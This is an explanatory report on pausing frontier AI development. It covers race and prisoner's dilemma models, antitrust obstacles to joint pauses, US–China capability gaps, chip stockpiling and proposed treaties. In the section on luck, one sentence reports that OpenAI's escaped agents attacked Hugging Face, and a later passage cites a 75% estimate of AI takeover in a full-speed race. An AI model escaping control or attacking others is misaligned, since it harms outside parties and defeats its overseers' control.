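Suppose companies A and B are equally advanced and each must choose whether to pause. A company gets 100 points if it builds very powerful AI first without a disaster, 50 if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. If both continue, they cut corners and the chance of disaster is 40%. If both pause to work on safety, it is 10%. If only one pauses, the other is sure to win and can be a little more careful, so the chance is 30%. (All these numbers are invented.)

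When both sides make the same choice, each wins half the time, so each averages 75 points if there is no disaster. If both continue, the chance of avoiding disaster is 60%, so each expects 60% of 75, or 45 points.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 67.5, B 67.5 | A 35, B 70 |
| **A continues** | A 70, B 35 | A 45, B 45 |

A does better by continuing, whether or not B pauses, and the same is true of B. So both continue and get 45 points each, although each would have got 67.5 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to AI companies in July 2026. Even the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that month accepted that no laboratory could slow down alone.

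The result depends on how much the companies mind losing. If a rival's safe success is worth 60 points instead of 50, a company whose rival pauses gets 72 points by pausing too and 70 by continuing, so pausing is now the better choice. If the rival continues, continuing is still better, by 48 points to 42. Each company therefore has to guess what the other will do, and should pause if it is more than 75% sure that the other will.

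Anthropic describes its own position in much this way in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warns of an enormous incentive to cheat, because a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Inspectors who can confirm a joint pause may be enough if companies prefer one, but the pause also needs penalties if each company would rather continue while the others stop. In the table, a 3-point penalty for continuing would be enough to sustain a joint pause.

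### Racing to the precipice

The payoff table takes the chance of disaster as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition determines that chance.

In their model, each of n teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

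A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team's safety is

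s = lead ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. To see why, suppose the leader chooses safety s and is ahead by Δ in capability. If the second team accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e) × s. To win, it must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it would then succeed with about that probability. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which means that s is greater than Δ ÷ e. A leader that takes more precautions than this tempts the second team to overtake it.

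For example, if the top two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.3 and e is 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the lead would raise the chance to 75%.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. These are the results from the paper's formulas when μ = 2.

| Teams and hostility | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
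|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A disaster is more likely when teams are more hostile to each other, and usually when there are more teams. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capabilities and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, when the relative importance of skill (μ) is 5 and hostility (e) is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

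A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, is more careful because it can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result of the race. Once it knows that a rival is close, it has a clear reason to take risks. Verifying a pause could therefore encourage risk-taking, because inspectors who check what each company is doing may also reveal how close the companies are.

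### What changes when luck matters

In that model, the smallest difference in score settles the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a score advantage of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

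When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to improve a state's chances, so states take fewer risks. This also changes the conclusion about information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back sharply on safety. In the case Emery-Xu et al. plot, with μ = 1.44 and hostility at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that.

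Nobody has measured m for AI. The paper suggests that m is high when developers understand how effort turns into results. AI companies can forecast some of the gains from larger runs fairly well, but a failed run or a good idea can easily outweigh a lead of a few weeks. It is therefore doubtful that revealing who is ahead would make inspections do more harm than good.

Armstrong and his co-authors also assumed that only the winner could cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own caution but is slowed just as much by it. With hostility at 0.9 and both states' safety counting equally, states that don't know their capabilities choose 45% less safety than they do when only the winner's safety counts. This version fits AI better in at least one respect, since OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI hadn't won the race.

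A larger lead isn't always safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a moderately hostile state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, a wider gap between very hostile states makes disaster more likely. A state that is far behind and dreads losing may have little reason to wait until the technology is safe.

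### What a leader loses by pausing alone

Amodei has said that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As a rough example, suppose a company is 13 weeks ahead of a rival and delays training by six weeks while continuing its research, and the rival keeps to schedule. If software improves tenfold a year, as in the earlier illustration, the company's lead shrinks to seven weeks by the time training resumes, then grows back to more than twelve weeks within a year of the start of the pause.

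The race model can convert these leads into levels of safety. One unit of capability in the model is the amount a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If dropping them would save 26 weeks and hostility is 0.75, the leader's safety is its lead divided by 19.5 weeks (26 × 0.75).

| When somebody wins the race | Leader's advantage | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time, without a delay | 13 weeks | 0.67 | 33% |
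| As training resumes | 7 weeks | 0.36 | 64% |
| 6 months after the halt began | 10.7 weeks | 0.55 | 45% |
| 1 year after the halt began | 12.3 weeks | 0.63 | 37% |
| At any time, if the company never catches up | 7 weeks | 0.36 | 64% |

A delay by the leader alone hurts its position most if the race ends soon afterwards. If powerful AI is still years away, a delay that stops only training has almost no effect on the lead. A delay that also stops research permanently reduces the lead.

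The percentages depend on invented inputs and on a model that leaves out luck, which exaggerates the effect of a small change in the lead. They also rest on the assumption that the six weeks are wasted. In the first row, the leader spends about 17 weeks on precautions and its rival about 4. The difference is exactly the 13-week lead, which gives the leader time for the extra precautions. If the work done during the delay counts towards those 17 weeks, the company has used six weeks of its lead early and lost nothing.

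How useful the work done during a pause is depends on how well it carries over to the AI that matters. Better protection for model weights would probably carry over, but lessons about aligning one model might be out of date two models later.

If a company with such a small lead stopped training for a year and its rival did not, the rival would pass it after three months. In the same illustration, the paused company would regain first place a little less than four months after it restarted, having spent more than a year in second. That assumes both companies' software kept improving equally fast. In reality, the rival would have better models to help with its research while it led, and might well stay ahead.

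Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory would change who was in front but wouldn't start the wider public deliberation it wants. A six-week pause would change who was in front only if the lead were shorter than six weeks. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* objects that Anthropic's reasoning leaves out other effects a lone pause might have. For example, in the version of the payoff table where companies prefer a joint pause, a costly and visible halt by A could make B trust A enough to stop as well. It wouldn't change B's choice in the original version, where B is better off continuing even if it is certain that A will stop.

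### Why companies can't simply agree to stop

An agreement to pause among the leading companies would protect each one's position, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anti-competitive agreements, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reasons, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could easily see a joint pause as a limit on output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

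Safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association said it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public. A court might be more sympathetic to a pause that guards against catastrophe, particularly as most of the people at risk are not the companies' customers. But the companies could face years of litigation before they find out, and damages of three times the harm if they lose. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

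The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers stop work on similar models.

- If each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
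- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. It still lets one company's failed test restrict another company's output.
- If the companies commit themselves to one another, the risk is greatest.

The commitments, inspections and penalties that would solve the prisoner's dilemma are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Under Geoffrey Irving's proposal, a company stops alone and adapts its terms as others join. This is legally safe at first, but it could become an illegal agreement as the companies increasingly set the terms together.

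The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty about antitrust law by issuing guidance, and they have opened an inquiry into collaboration among competitors. A law requiring developers to stop at a certain level of capability would remove most of the antitrust risk, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The law would also set penalties for developers that didn't stop. Felstead wants any antitrust exemption to be narrow, because a general one would give a few very large companies an excuse to restrict competition for their own benefit.

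Companies can take some steps without an agreement. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages AI companies to take measures similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. If companies each did this on their own, they would have better evidence of what the others were doing, although none would have promised to stop.

### How far behind is China?

Neither US competition law nor a US statute could bind Chinese developers to an American pause. How long the United States could pause alone without falling behind depends partly on its lead, and estimates of that lead from the second half of 2026 vary a good deal.

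- Lifland and colleagues put the US lead at about 4 to 8 months in August.
- Amodei's figure in November was that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long models that anyone can download took to match earlier scores by the best proprietary ones. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading US model of this kind, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.
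- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag between open and closed models of about four months, whether it used Epoch AI's capability index or METR's data on task length. It compares types of model instead of countries.
- ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays a measure from Bloomberg Intelligence that compares performance instead of time. The gap was 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months.

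These figures partly measure different things. A comparison of public models leaves out unreleased ones, and Anthropic has been holding back the general release of new frontier models. Raschka's 93 days may therefore understate the gap to the best US models. A Chinese model can also match an American one on tests but be less useful for research, and usefulness for research matters more than test scores for the rest of the race.

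Forecasts also disagree about whether trailing models will catch up or fall behind. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

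Mistakes about a rival's position can be harmful in themselves. Emery-Xu and his co-authors give the example of long-range missiles in the late 1950s. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet production, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Someone who relies on the smallest estimate of the US lead over China could make a similar mistake.

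### Would a US pause slow China too?

A six-month American pause might not erase the US lead, even if China is only six months from reaching the present US level. Lifland and his co-authors estimate that China would take about a year to catch up during a pause, because its progress depends on American progress. Chinese companies distil American models and use algorithms discovered in the United States. They can also steal from US companies, whose security is far too weak to stop a determined government.

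tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what China can do with its own chips, staff and data from what it gets from the United States. Besides distillation and espionage, they count smuggled computing power, practice tasks that Chinese companies buy for training, and the help that Chinese researchers get from using US models. They think the useful question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

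The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need 4 to 8 months to close the gap with American help, but 12 months without it. This implies that China would move at between a third and two thirds of its usual speed without that help. At half speed, it would close half of a six-month gap during a six-month US halt, so the United States would still be ahead by three months of progress at China's usual speed.

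China's progress would probably slow unevenly. Chinese developers could keep distilling the US models already on sale, and those models' outputs would remain plentiful if the pause moved American chips from research to serving customers. Progress would be harder near the frontier, where there would be no better models left to copy, but by then Chinese developers would have much better models to help with their own research. The one-year figure is an estimate by people who favour slowing down, and it is untested because there has been no US halt.

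A pause might eventually increase the US lead. If American companies race to superhuman AI with weak security, China could steal the result almost immediately. Lifland and colleagues think that if the companies used a pause to protect their models first, they could have a larger lead when it matters. However, companies could also improve security and block distillation without pausing. China would then have to rely on its own resources, so an American pause would no longer slow it, though the United States would start the pause further ahead.

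### The argument for staying ahead

Opponents of a pause by the United States alone fear that it would hand control of AI to an authoritarian government. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a general pause, and Fortune (2026) calls the worry about helping China long-standing. Anthropic argues more broadly that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

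This argument is weak against a short delay. Six weeks is only about a third of even a four-month lead, and the United States could speed up again if China came close. A research pause of more than a year is much harder to defend on these estimates, because China could catch up even without American help.

Between those extremes, the effect of a pause depends heavily on how long it takes to make powerful AI safe. In the race model, suppose that full precautions take six months and each country regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster (e = 1). The United States can take every precaution if it has a six-month lead, but its safety falls to 0.5 if only three months of that lead remain. Someone who believes this should protect the lead very carefully and use it only for safety.

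If the precautions take three years, safety is only 0.17 with a six-month lead and 0.08 with a three-month lead, so disaster is likely in both cases. Keeping the whole lead helps a little, but only an agreement with China could provide enough time. This is roughly why Lifland wants to pause and negotiate. Even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than most estimates of the US lead.

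For the same reason, Lifland and his co-authors don't claim that domestic rules would make AI safe. Using tentative numbers, they suppose that a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that strict US regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. They estimate that the United States could gain at most about a year of extra time by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

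### What the United States and China discussed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. In Washington in September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). They agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

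The Trump-Xi summit produced no binding agreement on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a plan for the two countries to continue talks and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. Trump said he would leave AI regulation as it was.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi again asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they still agreed on some minimum safeguards and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed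 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of these reports describes a limit on training or research. A channel for reporting incidents could still help, because a government that hears promptly about a rival's accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack. But neither government would learn from it whether the other had stopped a training run.

Each country would find it difficult to check that the other had paused. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses chips that have many other purposes. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of US and Soviet missiles, as evidence that rivals can verify limits on complex technology, but warns that such arrangements took decades to build. Until the two countries can inspect each other's computing, each government would have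 to trust that the other had paused, or keep enough chips in reserve to resume training quickly if it had not.

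## Do companies and states stockpile chips around a restriction?

A government that doesn't trust its rival to keep a pause has a reason to stockpile more chips than it currently needs. Stockpiling is easy under a restriction on training, because companies can keep buying chips throughout the pause, use them to serve customers, and switch them to training on the day it ends. A restriction on chip sales instead encourages anyone who expects it to buy before it begins, because nobody can legally add to their stock afterward.

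Suppose a company needs 10,000 new chips a year and expects a two-year ban on sales to start in six months. If it buys 20,000 now, it pays interest on the money, and some of the chips lose value before it needs them. If it waits until the ban starts, it can't buy any for two years. Even a rumour of a ban may be enough to make it buy early, because it can buy fewer chips later if no ban comes.

### Chinese purchases before US export controls

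The best evidence comes from China, where companies have faced a series of US restrictions since October 2022. The first stopped sales of the A100 and H100, Nvidia's best AI chips at the time. Nvidia then designed slower versions, the A800 and H800, which it could still sell there. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the orders, that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s due in 2023, and the rest was for deliveries in 2024. The United States restricted the A800 and H800 in October 2023, so much of the second batch probably never reached China.

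Baidu told investors in November 2023 that its chip reserve would let it keep improving its models for one or two years. Tencent said it had enough chips for at least a couple more generations of its model. Both companies wanted to reassure shareholders. Nobody found out whether their estimates were right, because Nvidia soon began selling China another weakened chip, the H20.

Buyers rushed again in early 2025. Press reports put Chinese orders for Nvidia's H20 chip at $16 billion or more in the first three months of the year. In April the US government began requiring a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales that quarter before the requirement, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Some of the demand was ordinary growth, since DeepSeek's success that winter had made many Chinese companies want to run its models.

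Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were also stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. Chinese customers had provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year, according to the same report. The United States restricted sales to China that December. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, later estimated that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its best processors at eight stacks each. Huawei publishes no such figures, so the estimate relies on the firm's own tracking of the supply chain. SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out around the end of 2025, a year after the restriction.

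Companies rush to buy chips before a restriction takes effect, but they get only what suppliers can deliver in time. The stock seems to last a year or two at most, though this is uncertain because Chinese developers were also smuggling chips and renting them abroad.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A developer that rents computing power has no stockpile of chips to fall back on. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers.

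On 19 November 2026 the United States restricted this route as well. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that their advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure used in export law, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each.

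At 30% utilisation, 760 H100s could do just under 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work across linked sites, because the rule counts those sites together. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Developers can't stockpile rented computing time, but a large training run takes about 90 days, so a Chinese developer could try to finish one before the deadline.

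Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source quoted by Reuters thought the restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Faisal notes, however, that the model was already behind schedule.

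The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* attributes Chinese developers' troubles to both the crackdown on distillation and the chip rule. If their progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effects of the two.

### Restricting purchases and restricting use

A training pause gives companies much less reason to buy chips early than export controls do, because it restricts using chips, not buying them. Companies can buy throughout the pause, and chips will be better and cheaper towards the end. A company that trusts the end date will buy its extra chips about six months before that date, to allow time for delivery. It would rush to buy before the pause only if it expected limits on chips to follow.

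Stockpiling is also harder to recognise during a training pause, because the chips a company buys will be used to serve customers. Their purchase looks like ordinary growth until the company switches them to training, whereas millions of unused memory stacks are obviously a reserve.

### What a stock is worth after three years

If a company buys $1 billion of chips at the start of a three-year pause, this is what they would be worth at the end. The estimate is based on the cost of buying the same computing power new, using Epoch AI's range for how fast computing power per dollar improves.

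| Yearly improvement per dollar | What $1 billion buys three years later | Value of the old chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 1.95 times as much | $510 million |
| 1.35-fold (best estimate) | 2.46 times as much | $410 million |
| 1.47-fold | 3.18 times as much | $310 million |

Old chips also use more power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that AI supercomputers' computing power per watt rose 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, three-year-old chips need 2.4 times as much electricity as new ones for the same work. A company short of power but not money may do better to replace old chips that still run.

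A fixed stock of chips also becomes a smaller share of the world's total as others add more. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. If that rate held for three years, a stock that began as 10% of the total would fall to 0.9%.

However, the old chips can still do as many FLOP as before. If software improves threefold a year, the same training run on them has 27 times the effective compute after three years. So although the stock was a poor investment, its owner can use it to train a far more capable model than when the pause began.

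### Why a larger stock makes breaking out more tempting

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop just before AI can improve itself without human help, but both keep adding chips. The longer they wait, the faster either side could move if it abandoned the agreement, and each knows this about the other.

This problem arises in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two countries make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. They hold back software from about 2030 while computing power keeps growing. The Project estimates that ten times the computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses this estimate to work out what would happen if the deal collapsed.

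| Year of collapse | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | about 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000 times | about 600 times | less than a day |

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that computing power isn't the only input and that some steps take time no matter how many chips there are. If an experiment takes a week, researchers must wait a week to build on its result. This makes the figure of 600 very doubtful. The fivefold rule is close to the earlier estimate for a tenfold cut in research compute, but there is little reason to trust it across a factor of 10,000.

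Applying the rule to shorter pauses requires less extrapolation. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI reports, the rule implies that a breakout would be about twice as fast after a one-year pause and seven times as fast after three years.

When a breakout takes a year, the other side has time to notice, protest and start racing too, but when it takes two weeks, whoever starts first may finish before anyone responds. A government that only suspects its rival of preparing to break out is then tempted to go first, much as both sides resumed nuclear testing in 1961. Forethought adds that there would be more rivals to suspect during the 2030s, as more companies and countries became capable of a breakout.

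### MIRI's draft agreement

One remedy is to put the whole stock of chips under inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces three limits.

- Nobody may do a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
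- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The limits are fairly consistent with each other. At 30% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 24 days to reach 10²² FLOP and more than six years to reach 10²⁴. But if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, within three years one chip could achieve what those 16 can now. This is why the draft also restricts research into better methods.

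The coalition would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones. Although new production will soon far exceed the present stock, Scher and colleagues argue that the number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share of the total, because today's chips might be enough to train a dangerous system. They don't think governments could rely on voluntary declarations, since each side would assume that the other was hiding some chips. Their draft instead uses sales records, mandatory reporting, power use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

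Even if its chips are known, a country could break out quickly by expelling the inspectors and starting to train. If the coalition scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would keep the chips because running existing models is so valuable, and would rely on the threat of enforcement to deter a breakout. They believe the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but that better methods could undermine it later. They accept that the political will doesn't exist. In the 2026 version of the paper, they concede that the agreement would give up the US lead, could expose sensitive information to inspectors, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

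### Plan A and mutual compute destruction

*Plan A* would let the stock of chips grow and make most of it destroyable. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, described two methods in a July 2026 interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. New American chips could stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips could need one from the United States. Alternatively, each country could build its new data centres where the other could easily seize them. For example, the United States could build in Mongolia and China could build in Canada. The staff would presumably destroy the chips before the other country could take them.

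The aim is to return both sides to roughly the computing power they had before the deal, with less risk of war than if one side had to bomb the other's territory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed that states deter one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Under *Plan A*, both sides would agree to install the means of sabotage in advance.

China's threat to destroy the American data centres if the United States broke the deal may not be credible, because China would expect to lose its own in return. By then, much of China's economy would depend on them. Forethought points out that nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but here that fear would protect the side that cheats.

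If China carried out the threat, it would also start the next race much further behind. In the scenario, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but each country keeps a reserve in storage that the other can't destroy, and China's is only a tenth the size of the American one. China would also have to act within days and destroy chip factories and robots too, or the United States could soon rebuild.

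Kokotajlo wants destroying data centres to have serious consequences, so that nobody does it over a trade dispute. He expects a government to do it only to stop something it fears even more. Asked by 80,000 Hours, he said he worries that both sides might hold back and let a very fast intelligence explosion happen. He still thinks several years of slower progress would leave the world better off than it is now. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, objects that *Plan A* explains in detail how governments would see and destroy each other's computing power but barely covers how they would make decisions together.

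The Project's team gives *Plan A*, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan happens. He told Axios' *First look* that it was worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

### Hidden chips

Both plans depend on how many chips the inspectors miss. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the *Plan A* scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team thinks governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors would find many of the others through customer records from companies such as Nvidia. The team estimates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

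The fivefold rule gives a similar answer. A secret project with 1.5% of the computing power would progress about 19 times more slowly than one with all of it. This assumes that the secret project has no better software than everyone else and can't obtain enough new chips to matter.

But 1.5% of a large stock is still a lot of chips. In one branch of the scenario, China hides the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, out of about 200 million worldwide. At 30% utilisation, those could complete a training run about 60 times the size of GPT-4's in 90 days. *Plan A* accepts this because it only requires the secret project to stay well behind the open ones. The MIRI draft forbids anyone from reaching a dangerous level at all, so hidden chips are a much bigger problem for it.

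Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that chip smuggling could prevent a deal even if both sides wanted one. China may not know where all its smuggled chips are, so it might be unable to prove to the United States that no secret project was using them. He would therefore either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them. The November rule could make this problem worse if developers that can no longer rent chips turn to smugglers. Inspectors can find a rented cluster in a large foreign data centre much more easily than a few thousand chips with false or missing paperwork.

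## Which designs leave less to catch up on?

AI Impacts gives two conditions for a rush after a pause: the pause ends suddenly, and developers can recover the progress they missed. Most alternatives to a fixed-length halt try to remove one of these conditions. Some let capability rise slowly throughout, so there is less to catch up on at the end. Others slow the research that would otherwise produce a stock of unused methods.

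### A ceiling that rises

A government could cap the size of training runs and raise the cap every year, instead of banning large runs. felipecalerof prefers this to a six-month halt because the cap can stay in place during the critical period just before AI becomes dangerous.

The equation used earlier, dE/dt = T × S, shows the difference. Suppose that without any restriction, a developer's training compute grows 2.6-fold a year and its software improves threefold, so effective compute grows 7.8-fold a year. Assume the critical window covers the capabilities that would normally arrive 12 to 24 months from now. One policy stops all training for six months but allows research. The other lets training compute grow only 1.3-fold a year for three years.

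With E starting at 1, the halted developer misses 1.8 units (7.8^0.5 − 1) and stays that far short afterwards. The capped developer's T × S grows 3.9-fold a year (1.3 × 3). Adding up T × S over time gives E = 1.51 × 3.9^t − 0.51 after t years.

| | No restriction | Six-month halt | Three-year rising cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI enters the window | 12 months | 13.2 months | 15.0 months |
| AI leaves the window | 24 months | 24.2 months | 32.7 months |
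| Time in the window | 12 months | 11.0 months | 17.6 months |
| Speed of progress just after the restriction ends | normal | 2.8× normal | 5.3× normal |

The halt shortens the window by a month, while the cap lengthens it by more than five months. But the cap leaves a larger overhang, because after three years the developer could have eight times as much training compute as the rule allows. Abolishing the cap overnight would therefore cause a bigger jump than the one after the halt. The government could instead let the ceiling rise 5.2-fold a year, twice as fast as training compute would normally grow. The developer would then close the eightfold gap over another three years, and progress would settle at about a third above its normal speed.

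The cap also works less well if software improves quickly. The cap eventually slows progress by about a third if software improves threefold a year, but by only a fifth if it improves tenfold, because more of the progress then comes from research that the cap doesn't limit.

Inspectors can check a ceiling on run size fairly easily, since a very large run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and is hard to disguise. Developers would more likely get around the ceiling by staying under it, for example by training several smaller models for different tasks. A cap also gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts, because as chips and methods improve, more developers can afford to reach it and each would gain more by exceeding it. felipecalerof suggests slowly raising the ceiling until larger runs become physically impractical, which would leave little room for a jump in run size when the cap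 ends.

### Caps and taxes on research

felipecalerof wouldn't rely on a training ceiling alone, because most better methods come from the rest of a company's R&D compute. He would cap the total R&D compute that each company may use in a year, put a progressive tax on R&D compute below the cap, and keep the ceiling on single runs as a backstop. The tax would start above a threshold so that small developers paid nothing. Companies that could show they had made faster progress safe would get a higher cap.

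A cap fixes the amount of research and leaves the cost to the industry uncertain, while a tax does the reverse. Suppose research compute costs $2 per chip-hour and a 50% tax raises this to $3. A company that expects $2.80 of benefit from another chip-hour won't buy it. A year later, better methods may have raised the benefit to $3.20, so the company will buy it. The tax therefore releases some of the overhang as it builds up, but it also restrains research less over time unless the government keeps raising it. felipecalerof would use caps against dangers that may arrive suddenly, such as losing control of an AI system, and taxes against harms that grow gradually.

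Larsen and Dean expect that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power would gain about a year. This limit loosens over time because it is a share of a growing total. The company in their example used 64% of its computing power for capabilities research before the limit. If its total grows 2.6-fold a year, 15% of it after 18 months is about as much computing power as that original 64%. If the rule then ended, the company could still multiply its research compute about fourfold by taking chips back from customers. A cap at a fixed number of chips wouldn't loosen, but the gap between the chips a company had and those it could use for research would grow every year.

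Either kind of cap leaves a smaller software overhang than a training-only pause does, because researchers with fewer chips find fewer methods to apply later.

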